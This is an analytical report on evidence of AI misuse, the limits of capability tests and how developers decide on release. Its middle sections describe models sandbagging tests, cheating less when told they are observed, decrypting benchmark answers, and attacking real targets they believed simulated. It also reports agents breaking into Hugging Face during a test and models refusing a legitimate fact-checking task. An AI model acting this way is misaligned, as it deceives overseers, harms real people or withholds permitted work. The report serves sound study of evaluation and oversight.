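OpenAI's most recent influence report, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026), covers one Russian and one Iranian campaign. The Russian operators secretly controlled a research centre in Latin America, where local staff wrote much of what the centre published. The staff seem not to have known whom they worked for, according to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026). *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that OpenAI rated the Russian campaign Category 5, the first it had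 disrupted at that level, but that the operators used ChatGPT mainly to write internal reports to a superior.

A campaign's reach is therefore a poor measure of what the model contributed to it. This campaign apparently owed much of its success to people who believed they had ordinary research jobs. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes another Russian campaign, which built an elaborate website around a fake ranking of countries but appears to have reached only small audiences.

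### Common harms and rare ones

Hacking, fraud and influence operations recur in the companies' reports. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), the full version of its February report, lists only scams, covert influence and one case of targeting. Biological misuse is rare in what companies publish, and none of Anthropic's five cases involves a finished weapon or an attack. Chemical weapons are not among Anthropic's seven areas. These gaps are some evidence that biological and chemical misuse is uncommon on the major platforms, since companies look hard for it. They are a poor guide to how likely it is in future, and a single success could do more damage than thousands of frauds.

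The records also include kinds of harm that misuse assessments have mostly neglected. Anthropic describes a consultant who used Claude to build a surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service, designed to monitor about 25 million SIM cards and to avoid a legal requirement for court orders. In one of six cases it reports related to conventional weapons, a group in Yemen used Claude in place of software engineers to write guidance software for a rocket, which appears to have failed in its test. Anthropic has since developed tests of models' ability to help with conventional weapons and with locating people for military targeting.

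Anthropic found no misuse of its most capable models, the Fable and Mythos classes, apart from one case of distillation. The company credits its safeguards for this, at least in the case of hacking. The safeguards may well have helped, but the general public cannot use Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which also reduces the number of attempts at misuse.

### New abilities or faster old ones

In most recorded misuse, language models speed up familiar work. Anthropic writes that none of the hacking operations depended on an entirely new technique. Attackers used stolen passwords, unpatched systems and deceptive emails, as they had for years, but the attacks required less labour. One person could handle dozens of victims at once, and some breaches took two or three hours.

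Even when a model only saves labour, it can give an individual a new ability. A single French-speaking activist targeted 42 organisations connected with European politics, broke into at least 14 of them, and built a searchable database of personal information with tens of millions of entries. Previously, this would probably have required a team of specialists.

Anthropic argues that criminals and state hackers now differ in intent rather than sophistication, and CyberScoop opened its coverage with this claim. The evidence for it is weaker than it appears. The student hackers in China described in Anthropic's report were studying computing, and one had already interned at a security company. The weapons developers already had expertise in their hardware. More importantly, a collection of the most notable cases would not include beginners who tried to hack with Claude and failed. The published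 cases show that some individuals can now do what used to take a team, but not how often an ordinary criminal who tries will succeed.

In May 2026, Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* described the first attacker Google had found using an exploit that it believes AI helped develop for a previously unknown software flaw. The attacker planned to use the exploit widely, and Google thinks its discovery may have prevented that. The Chinese students had Claude search security products for flaws around the clock, and it found several that were previously unknown. People have always found such flaws, but they used to be scarce, so an attacker who can find them steadily has an ability that few attackers had before.

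### What providers cannot see

A provider can observe an operation only while someone is using its model. Once an influence campaign goes live, Anthropic can no longer observe it and has to rely on public information and other companies to learn what happened next. If an attacker spreads the work across several models, each company sees only a fragment, which may look harmless. Some business customers have agreements that the provider will keep no record of their conversations, and the covert service in the chikungunya case used such an arrangement. When thieves use a customer's stolen credentials, the records identify the customer.

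The largest gap is the private use of open-weight models, which their developers can't monitor. The surveillance system in Mali runs entirely on local models, so Anthropic's ban on the consultant who designed it had no effect on the system. A Chinese researcher who used Claude to write software for attacking air defences ran a private model alongside it.

Anthropic knows about these private models only because their users also used Claude. Its records would miss anyone who used only private models, and the most careful attackers have the strongest reasons to do that. Open-weight models are only months behind the leading closed ones in hacking, so fewer cases in the companies' reports could mean either that attackers had given up or that they had switched to models nobody monitors.

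Other evidence can fill part of this gap. A hacked company can call in investigators, and a social network can find fake accounts regardless of which model wrote their posts. Planning a biological attack may leave no such trace. If someone asked a private model for help, there would be no victims until the attack, and the only earlier signs might be an order for materials or a colleague's suspicions.

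## What test results can and cannot say about risk

Records of misuse have large gaps, so estimates of future harm have to rely largely on tests. But a test score usually measures only one of the factors that determine harm, and it can be too low or too high.

### From a score to expected harm

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) calculates the expected harm from one kind of attack by multiplying the number of attempts, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from each success. The harm that AI adds is the difference between the result with AI and the result without it:

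added harm = (attempts × success rate × damage, with AI) − (attempts × success rate × damage, without AI)

Suppose criminals attempt 1,000 attacks a year without AI, 2% succeed, and each success costs $1 million. The expected harm is $20 million a year. If a model raises the number of attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 3%, expected harm rises to $45 million. An uplift trial doesn't measure how many more people would try, so someone who knew only the new success rate would estimate $30 million. Defences can lower the success rate or limit the damage. If they halved the new success rate, expected harm would fall to $22.5 million, close to the original level, even though the model would be as capable as before.

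*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* tries to estimate such numbers for nine kinds of cyberattack. It breaks the number of attempts down into the number of attackers and how often each one attacks. For one scenario, nine security experts estimated how both of these, along with the success rate and the damage, would change if a model reached a given score on two hacking benchmarks. Language models acting as experts provided more estimates. A companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), explains the last stage, in which a simulation repeatedly draws values from the experts' ranges to show how uncertain the total is.

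In seven of the nine scenarios, the leading models of 2025 raised expected harm. All four quantities (the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the amount of damage) contributed to the increase, so a test of success rates alone would have missed part of it. The human experts disagreed far more about the other three quantities than about the chance of success, and they disagreed more when the benchmark task was harder. The researchers advise against using their exact figures for decisions. The exercise is more useful for showing where the uncertainty lies. Much of it concerns attackers' behaviour and the damage they cause, which hacking benchmarks don't measure.

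### A chain of steps

Most attacks need several things to go right. If an attack has five independent steps, each with a 50% chance of success, the chance that all five succeed is 0.5⁵, or 3.1%.

| Chance at each step | Chance of passing all five |
|---|---|
| 50% at every step | 3.1% |
| One step certain, the other four at 50% | 6.3% |
| 80% at every step | 33% |

If an attack requires five independent steps, each with a 50% chance of success, a model that makes one step certain doubles the overall chance of success, while a model that raises every step to 80% multiplies it by more than ten. A model with a perfect score on a test of one step can therefore add less risk than a model that moderately improves every step, and that test would not detect the improvement across all the steps.

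The effect also depends on how hard the step was to begin with, so testers learn most from testing the step at which most people fail. If one step had a 5% chance of success and the other four each had a 50% chance, a model that made success at the hard step certain would multiply the overall chance by 20.

Researchers often study the step that is easiest to measure. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) sets out a six-part cyberattack scenario, from the number of attackers to the economic damage, but estimates only the chance of successfully developing and deploying malware. The researchers chose this part because coding benchmarks already existed. That is a sensible place to start, but an estimate for one part can't give the chance that the whole attack succeeds.

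Real steps are also rarely independent. Suppose half of all attackers are skilled and have a 90% chance of passing each of five steps, while the other half have a 10% chance. The average chance at each step is still 50%, but about 30% of attackers now pass all five, and nearly all of them are skilled. Multiplying the averages would give 3.1%, too low by a factor of more than nine. Making one step certain would raise overall success only from 30% to 33%, because the skilled attackers would probably have passed that step anyway. In the Active Site trial, too, the same people tended to succeed at several of the laboratory tasks.

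Attackers may get two attempts at each step, which would raise a 50% chance of success to 75% and the chance of passing all five steps to 24%. But a second attempt helps only if the attacker notices the first failure, and in hacking, an early mistake can alert a defender and make every later step harder.

Analysts can account for this by estimating the chance of passing each step among people who have passed the earlier ones, as *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* does. Multiplying those chances gives the correct chance of passing every step, but measuring them requires a trial that follows the same people through the whole sequence.

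### Errors that make risk look smaller

One success proves that a model can do a task, but repeated failure is much weaker evidence that it cannot. If a model fails all of 20 attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 14%. Zhang quotes David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". The same month, Anthropic acknowledged that even after extensive testing it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction.

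Weak elicitation can hide an ability completely, as a low token limit would have done on AISI's cyber range The Last Ones. Tests can also be too easy to establish an upper limit on a model's ability. METR (2026) ran into this problem in June 2026 when it tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. It used background information from Anthropic and earlier trends to judge that the model was roughly as capable as expected. These were not misuse tests, but several biology tests have the same problem now that models have reached those tests' ceilings.

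Results can also be out of date by the time they appear. Hong and colleagues published the Active Site trial in February 2026, about six months after it ended, and by then developers had released stronger models.

Trials are usually much shorter than a serious attacker's preparations. Anthropic's November 2026 system card, quoted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), describes planning exercises in which participants had 16 hours. Graders estimated that plans made with Mythos 5.2 would take 15 working days to reproduce without it, compared with 8.4 for plans made with Opus 5.5. Yet no plan has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model evidently saved time without making the plans workable, and a two-day exercise can't show whether people with several months would fix the remaining problems. Teams also had trouble with the software around the model, which may have hidden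 some of its ability. Mowshowitz thinks this small improvement is unlikely to be dangerous, but doubts that the method would give advance warning of a sudden jump.

A model might also underperform deliberately, which is called sandbagging. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) describes earlier research in which leading models did badly on tests of dangerous abilities but kept their general performance. Bad actors could also train a model to fail, as *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) points out, so sandbagging doesn't require a model with aims of its own. There is less evidence that models sandbag without being told to, though *Option-Order Randomisation* also cites a 2024 study in which some did.

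Sandbagging is easy to detect when it pushes a model's score well below chance. On a test with four options per question, a model that guesses at random should score about 25%. If it gets only 10 of 100 questions right, it is probably identifying many of the correct answers and avoiding them, because guessing would produce a score that low only about once in 7,000 tests. Psychologists use the same reasoning to detect people who fake mental impairment. But a model that deliberately scored 25% or 50% would pass this check. Researchers can also look for unusual patterns in a model's choice of options, but *Option-Order Randomisation* warns that a sophisticated model could imitate a normal pattern.

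To test detection methods, researchers create models that they know are sandbagging, often through "password-locking", which means training a model to do badly unless the prompt contains a password. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, one team prepared five models, some trained to underperform and others to act as decoys. A second team had to work out which models were underperforming, and on which tests. A model that had learned to sandbag by itself might be harder to catch than one trained to do so by researchers. According to *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026), detectors that use a model's internal activity work better on some models than others and generalise poorly across kinds of deception. Other researchers try to recover hidden abilities through further training, which could help even when nobody can tell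 whether the model is sandbagging.

### Models that suspect a test

Recent models often recognise that they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2, which used tools that read the model's internal activity. In 43% of transcripts, the audit found evidence that the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about how, or how much, the model's behaviour changed, so readers can't correct for the effect.

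A small experiment suggests that telling a model it is being tested can greatly change its behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task designed to tempt them to cheat. Fable 5.2, the same model as Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards, cheated in 34% of runs, but in 7% when the prompt began with a line explaining that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line barely affected the older Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. peralice calls the result very tentative because it comes from a few days' work on one artificial task.

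Both findings come from alignment tests, which measure what a model chooses to do. Most misuse assessments instead measure how well a model can do when it tries. If a model recognises such a test and still does its best, the score is valid. A fall in cheating shows that a model can behave differently under observation, which makes sandbagging more plausible, but it doesn't show that scores for hacking or biology are too low. Recognising a test is more likely to distort the results of safeguard tests, because refusing is also a choice. If a model refuses more often when it suspects a test, its safeguards will look stronger than they are in ordinary use.

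A mistaken belief that nothing is real can also make a model behave worse. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied the attacks on real people during AISI's July hacking test in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. In simulated repeats, Mythos 5 often concluded that its targets were simulated and gave invalid reasons. Models from other companies did similar things. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even when the model has concluded that it is in a simulation. This is sensible because a model that reasons this badly in a test could make the same mistake with a real target.

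### Errors that make risk look larger

A model that recognises a test can also score too high. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp* (2026) discusses a test of how well models find obscure information on the web. Answers to such tests leak into academic papers, blog posts and code repositories, where a model may find them while searching. In some cases, Claude Opus 4.6 also worked out which test it was taking and decrypted the answers. Scores gained in these ways can overstate how much a model would help a real attacker, who has no answer key to find.

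Expert testers can get more out of a model than novices can. In the trial by Zhang, Knight and colleagues, novices working with models usually scored below the models working alone. An expert's results therefore overstate the help a beginner would get, but they may be about right for a trained attacker.

Most tests also leave out defenders. AISI's Zero Energy range had no security team, and tests based on written plans for a biological attack don't include suppliers who screen orders or colleagues who might become suspicious.

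Trials also don't measure intent. Researchers pay volunteers to attempt a task, whereas very few people would want to carry out a mass attack. A trial estimates the chance that someone who tries will succeed, and if nobody tries, a higher chance adds no harm. But more people may try if attacks become easier, so analysts can't assume that the number of attempts will stay at its historical level.

Weak elicitation makes a test understate risk and leaving out defences makes it overstate risk, but these errors don't reliably cancel out. Suppose weak elicitation hides two thirds of a model's true success rate. The measured rate is still about three times too high if defenders would stop nine attacks in ten, and nearly three times too low if they would stop only one in ten. How worrying a test result is therefore depends on defences that the test did not include.

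### How much evidence to wait for

In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), Peppin, Reuel and colleagues concluded that the available evidence did not show an immediate biological risk from the models of the time. They found four studies of whether language models help people plan biological attacks. One had no comparison with people using only the internet. The RAND and OpenAI trials found no statistically significant effect, and Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from Claude 3 without giving the number of participants.

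Peppin and colleagues also objected to the studies' focus on finding information, which is an early stage of an attack. An attacker would still have to obtain materials, make the biological agent, test it and release it. They knew of no study that connected better information with success at those later stages. They recommended analysing the whole process and paying more attention to AI models built specifically for biology, though they thought that using these well still took advanced skills.

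Peppin and colleagues' conclusion about information is now out of date, because later trials found that models greatly improved people's answers and written protocols. Their objection about later stages has held up better. When Active Site tested some of the physical work, it found much smaller effects than the written tests had suggested, and its trial did not cover obtaining materials or releasing anything. Peppin and colleagues themselves wrote that it would be irresponsible to dismiss the possibility of future risk.

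A 2026 review by Stephen Turner, a data scientist with about 15 years' experience in and around biodefence, is also mainly about the gap between what biosecurity tests measure and real-world risk. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026), a short article introducing the review, describes an attempt to have AI agents check the review's facts and statistics. Nearly every model refused at some point because of the subject, and Turner went back to checking by hand, an example of how precautions against misuse can slow research on the danger.

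The main argument against waiting for proof of a rare catastrophic risk is that the proof might come only when the catastrophe happens. If releasing a model has a 2% chance of leading to an attack that costs $100 billion, the expected loss is $2 billion. A precaution that halves the chance is therefore worth up to $1 billion, even though the attack would probably never have happened even without the precaution.

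A weakness of this argument is that it can justify almost any restriction if someone assumes enough damage, which is among the hardest quantities for experts to estimate. The argument is most convincing when a mistake would be permanent. A company can relax a filter that proves unnecessary or withdraw a closed model that proves dangerous, but it can't recall an open-weight model. It is therefore reasonable to ask for stronger evidence before imposing a burdensome restriction on a closed model than before delaying the release of open weights.

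### Novices or trained people

The case for testing novices to get an early warning is that they far outnumber trained biologists. Suppose a country has 300 million people with no training and 200,000 with doctorates in biology, and one person in a million in each group would attempt a biological attack. There would be 300 untrained potential attackers and, on average, 0.2 trained ones. If a model gave each untrained attacker a 0.01% chance of success, the expected number of successful attacks by that group would be 0.03. Each trained attacker would need a 15% chance of success for the trained group to match that.

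Trained people may well be the first to reach a dangerous level of ability with a model's help. They know what to ask, can recognise a bad answer and have practised the manual work. If novices can complete a difficult procedure with a model's help, people with partial training could probably have done so with an earlier model, so a novice trial may detect the risk late.

The calculation also assumes that trained people are no more likely than anyone else to attempt an attack. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, had members with advanced scientific training. US investigators attributed the 2001 anthrax letters to a biodefence researcher. Two cases are too few to estimate a rate, but they are a reason not to treat the number of trained attackers as negligible.

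Many people have more skill than complete beginners but less than leading specialists. Peppin and colleagues cite estimates that only about 30,000 people worldwide have the skills and access to materials needed for a biological attack. A model that filled particular gaps for biologists just outside that group could enlarge it many times over. Trials with only complete beginners or leading specialists would not measure this effect.

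By mid-2026, nobody appeared to have published a hands-on laboratory trial with trained biologists. The Los Alamos and Active Site participants were novices, and Anthropic's biologists only wrote plans. Such a trial is difficult partly because trained people differ so much in experience that the stronger ones could easily end up in one group by chance.

A crossover trial would reduce this problem. Each person would do one task with a model and a similar task without it, and half would use the model first. Researchers could then compare each person's two results. If the correlation between those results were 0.8, the trial would need about a tenth as many participants as one with two separate groups. The disadvantages are that people may learn from the first task, that the two tasks have to be equally difficult, and that everyone has to stay for both. Even so, a crossover trial seems the best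 way to get an early warning from the laboratory. Researchers could then run larger trials with novices less often, to check whether the ability was spreading.

### Secrecy and replication

These trials would be more convincing if other researchers could repeat them, but much of the evidence is secret. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* describes the report, which followed two years of testing, as the institute's first public analysis of the trends. Some of this secrecy is justified, since dangerous details should stay private.

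Secrecy makes mistakes shared across studies harder to find. Peppin and colleagues point out that most of the early studies they reviewed involved the same consultancy, Gryphon Scientific. If its tasks or grading had a flaw, several apparently separate results could have been wrong in the same way, and outsiders would have had little chance of noticing.

A later independent review of participants' notebooks from the Active Site trial changed the explanation for many of the failures without requiring a new trial. The tasks were harmless, so sharing the records carried less risk than sharing records of a weapons exercise would. Being able to check results this way is a strong practical reason to use harmless proxy tasks, even though they test the real danger only indirectly.

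When the material is dangerous, a second team with security clearance could rerun the test privately. Testers can also publish details such as the number of participants, the time and computing budget, and the complete results for each group without revealing any questions. For example, AISI could publish the two success rates behind its odds ratio of 4.7 without disclosing any information about virology. Zhang also recommends that testers specify the assumed threat actor before the test begins, as medical researchers register their plans before a trial.

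## How developers use the results to decide on release

Most leading developers use a safety framework, a policy written in advance, to decide whether to release a model. Each company defines capability thresholds in its framework, such as the ability to help a novice make a known biological weapon. It then runs tests meant to show whether a new model has reached a threshold. If the model has, the company adds safeguards, restricts access or stops work until the safeguards are ready.

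Anthropic published the first version of its framework in September 2023, and OpenAI followed in December. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent analysis, Google DeepMind was the third company to publish one, in May 2024. The companies write these policies themselves and revise them often; Anthropic's has been through nine versions.

### Where the thresholds lie

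The current thresholds come from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

| Developer | Biological and chemical weapons | Hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Lower: significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. Upper: can stand in for the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon | No separate threshold |
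| OpenAI | High: gives novices meaningful help to create a known threat. Critical: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the work without human intervention | High: removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating attacks on reasonably hardened targets. Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, without human guidance |
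| Google DeepMind | A "tracked" level for significant risks and a "critical" level for severe ones, in a category that also covers radiological and nuclear weapons | A critical level only |

OpenAI measures how much a model helps novices compared with the tools available in 2021, before chatbots were widely used. For its upper threshold, Anthropic uses a comparison with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. Because these baselines are fixed, small increases are less likely to build up unnoticed.

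The thresholds cover only very large harms. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. It removed persuasion from its framework in 2025 because the risk did not fit that definition. Google DeepMind still has a critical level for harmful manipulation. The companies mostly leave ordinary fraud, one of the most common kinds of recorded misuse, to their usage rules.

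### Who decides, and on what evidence

OpenAI first runs automated tests. For each test, it sets in advance a score that indicates the model may have crossed a threshold. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and can ask for slower studies, such as laboratory trials. The group then makes a recommendation, which OpenAI's leadership can reject. OpenAI tests a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, and treats the result as a lower bound on what users might later achieve.

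Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" to warn that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. If a model reaches an alert threshold but still seems far from the critical level, the company may change the threshold. This is reasonable when a test has become too easy, but a company could also do it to suppress an inconvenient warning.

Anthropic no longer specifies most of its tests in advance, because it thinks the science is too immature. It asks for "a strong argument" that the risk is low, and publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months. The chief executive and a designated officer make the final decision. Anthropic is more candid about the limits of the tests under this approach, but outsiders have no number to check the decision against.

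All three companies allow themselves to consider what competitors do. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if it confirms that another developer has released a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. It must first judge that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase overall risk and announce the change publicly, and it must keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's. Google DeepMind counts the availability of similar, poorly protected models as a reason to think its own release adds little risk. At Anthropic, a decision that relies heavily on this argument needs approval from the board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that chooses some of the directors.

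In February 2026, Anthropic made its policy depend more on what competitors do. It had previously committed to reducing its models' risks to an acceptable level regardless of what other companies did. It now argues that if careful companies paused alone, the least careful would set the pace of development. The argument has some merit, but every company could use it to justify not pausing.

### The biological safeguards of 2025

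When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, its *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed a model to be released with standard safeguards only if it was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, and otherwise required a stricter set, known as ASL-3. Anthropic's trials had found enough uplift in planning that the company could no longer rule out that the model would meaningfully help novices, so it applied the stricter safeguards without concluding that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold.

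Those safeguards include filters that screen conversations for dangerous biology, exemptions for trusted users, rewards for people who report jailbreaks, and stronger protection against theft of the model. OpenAI made a similar choice that July with ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that could carry out tasks online. It treated the system as High in biology despite having no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm.

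Both companies could take this precaution and still release their products. Most customers never ask about dangerous biology, so the filters affected only a small part of their use of the models.

### Mythos Preview and Astra

In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because of its hacking ability, and gave access only to selected organisations for defensive security work. The decision was at the company's discretion, since no hacking threshold in its policy required it. In an update that month, Anthropic had clarified that it could still take precautions beyond those the policy required, including pausing development.

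On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached its Critical threshold for hacking ability. For a model at that level, OpenAI's framework required it to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet new security requirements, but other work continued.

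OpenAI had already stopped some training for two weeks after AI agents taking a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-hosting company. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), its largest planned training run was still on hold. The company also said it would revise its Preparedness Framework. In 2025 it had written that it expected to do so before any of its models reached the Critical level.

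By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that, in tests led by experts, the model found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and combined them into working attacks. Whether this amounts to "many" critical systems is a matter of judgement, but OpenAI chose the more cautious reading. It later gave GPT-6.2 Astra the same rating. Both models succeeded on the UK AI Security Institute's Zero Energy range, which is consistent with that rating.

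OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning. It offered the model widely but at first limited advanced security work to a small group of testers, and planned to give more defenders access later. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview, which gives protection even if the filters fail, because most attackers can't reach the model. OpenAI's approach lets far more people benefit but depends much more on the filters. OpenAI acknowledged that its checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including defensive security and tasks with no obvious connection to hacking.

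The framework evidently affected what OpenAI did, since the company delayed training, restricted access and paid for expensive monitoring. It is less clear how the company decided that the safeguards were good enough. *Path to Astra* reports that the model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of hacking jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But the announcement does not specify what rate would have stopped the release, and OpenAI was deciding what a Critical model required while it prepared to launch one.

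### What "cannot rule out" changes

A company can require evidence that a model is dangerous before it adds safeguards, or it can add them unless it has evidence that the model is safe. A company that adds safeguards because it "cannot rule out" a danger is taking the second approach. The same trial result can lead to opposite decisions depending on which approach the company takes.

Suppose a company will tolerate an increase of up to 10 percentage points in novices' success at a harmless proxy task. In its trial, 20% succeed without the model and 26% with it:

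| People in each group | Difference (95% interval) | Add safeguards if uplift is significant? | Add safeguards unless more than 10 points is ruled out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 points (−6 to 18) | No | Yes |
| 1,000 | 6 points (2 to 9.7) | Yes | No |

If a developer needs safeguards only when a trial finds a risk, it can avoid them by running a trial too small to find anything. If weak evidence counts against release, the developer has a reason to pay for a better trial. This is a strong argument for the second rule, because the developer has the model and the money to test it. Tests also tend to miss abilities that users discover later with better tools and more practice, which is another argument for that rule.

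The main objection to saying "we cannot rule it out" is that no test can rule out every possible danger. Unless a company states how much uplift it would tolerate and how sure it wants to be, the phrase could apply to any capable model. It also doesn't show how strong the evidence is. A company could use it for a model that probably crosses the threshold or for one it has barely tested, and readers may take it as proof of danger in either case.

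The rule also becomes harder to follow as its consequences for the company grow. A company loses little by adding a biology filter but could lose its position in the market by halting development. When OpenAI could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, it paused only part of its work.

Anthropic's upper biological threshold raises a similar problem. In March 2025 the company added a threshold for substantial help to moderately resourced state weapons programmes, according to its public log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026). In February 2026 it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help such programmes. It rewrote the policy that month, and in May it revised the threshold for new weapons, which now concerns whether a model can replace rare experts. In June it judged that Mythos 5 could not replace them. The new definition is more precise and may be better, but when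 a company can redefine a threshold as its models approach it, someone outside the company needs to check the change.

When a company cannot rule out that a model is dangerous, it is sensible to add filters and temporary limits on access, because the company can remove them if better evidence shows they are unnecessary. It would be reasonable to require stronger evidence of danger for a long halt, provided the company has said beforehand what that evidence would be.

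### A statistical rule

In July 2026, researchers from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights proposed a more exact test. Under *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, a model gives "material uplift" if it improves people's plans on at least one measure, such as technical accuracy or the estimated chance of success. The improvement has to be statistically significant after a correction for the number of measures, and at least 10% of the measure's scale, or 10 points on a scale from 0 to 100.

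The model also has to pass both tests in two comparisons. The first is between plans that people wrote with the model from the start and plans that others wrote using only public tools. The second is between people's original plans and the versions they revised with the model.

The researchers applied the rule to an unreleased model, with 527 participants who had little relevant training. Specialists graded all the plans without knowing which had involved the model. Only the radiological plans showed material uplift. In biology, specialists rated 19% of the model's instruction as expert-level, above the study's 10% cut-off, but the model did not improve people's plans enough to count as material uplift.

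Before release, the developers trained the model further to address the radiological problem and updated its content filters. In a retest, the model no longer exceeded the limits.

Naming the limit in advance also makes it harder to explain away a bad result. But the rule puts the burden of proof back on those who suspect danger, because a difference that isn't statistically significant counts as staying within the limit. The biology comparison of plans written from scratch had 49 people with the model and 90 without. If the correction covered 20 measures, a conventional calculation gives the comparison an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was at least about 0.7 standard deviations, which is large. A small retest would be easier to pass because it would also be likely to miss smaller differences.

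Requiring uplift in both comparisons makes a false alarm less likely, but it can miss a model that gives an attacker the one kind of help they need. For chemical weapons, the model improved some practical aspects of existing plans but not their science, and the study did not count this as material uplift.

A better rule would allow three outcomes. A trial could show that uplift exceeds the limit, show that it is below the limit, or be inconclusive. After an inconclusive trial, the developer could apply temporary safeguards while it ran a larger one.

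### Developers as their own examiners

A company that tests its own model chooses the tests, decides how much effort to put into them and interprets the results, and it loses money if it delays a release. This conflict of interest can bias the assessment even if everyone acts honestly. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers. Anthropic judged that these gaps posed little risk, but outsiders could not verify that judgment.

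The staff who do this work also depend on the company. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI says the team still exists.

The Michael Dukakis Institute, an American policy institute, credits OpenAI with disclosing facts about Astra that were against its own interest. But it objects that OpenAI both defined "Critical" and judged whether Astra met the definition, so outsiders can't tell how the rating compares with another developer's. Some of those disclosures also affect how far the tests can be trusted. For example, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra's written reasoning was less revealing than its predecessor's, which makes it harder to tell whether the model is performing as well as it can.

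The companies' policies require little outside review of misuse risks. Anthropic must obtain a full external review only if a model has crossed its threshold for automating AI research and the public version of the risk report omits important information. Crossing a biological threshold does not trigger this requirement, though Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can ask for a review. OpenAI's framework provides for outside testing when the company thinks a release warrants it and a suitable tester is available.

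In late 2026 both companies went further than these policies required. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six staff members of METR, the nonprofit evaluation group, access similar to an employee's. It compared them to examiners who work inside a bank. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

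OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as outside assessors. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Outsiders with this kind of access can see whether a company dropped an unfavourable test or made too little effort to bring out a model's abilities, which they couldn't learn from a finished report. But the comparison with bank examiners overstates their power, because examiners have legal powers and a bank can't end their visit. A delay in publication could also matter a great deal if it lasted until after a release. These groups are better known for studying models' autonomy, deception and internal workings than for assessing biological weapons, so the companies would still need other specialists to check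 the evidence on those weapons.

Many developers publish much less about how they decide. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, compiled before Anthropic rewrote its policy in 2026, lists 12 companies with published frameworks. None is Chinese, so the list leaves out DeepSeek and Z.ai, whose open-weight models are among the most capable that anyone can download. Companies that aren't on the list may still test their models. Z.ai, for example, delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 to test its controls. But without a published threshold, outsiders can't know what result would have led it to keep the weights private.

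Even companies with a framework may leave out details outsiders need, such as what kind of attacker they have in mind or how they ran their biological tests. In the comparison of spring 2025 reports with the STREAM standard, Google's report was the least complete.

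## Cooperation between sectors and between countries

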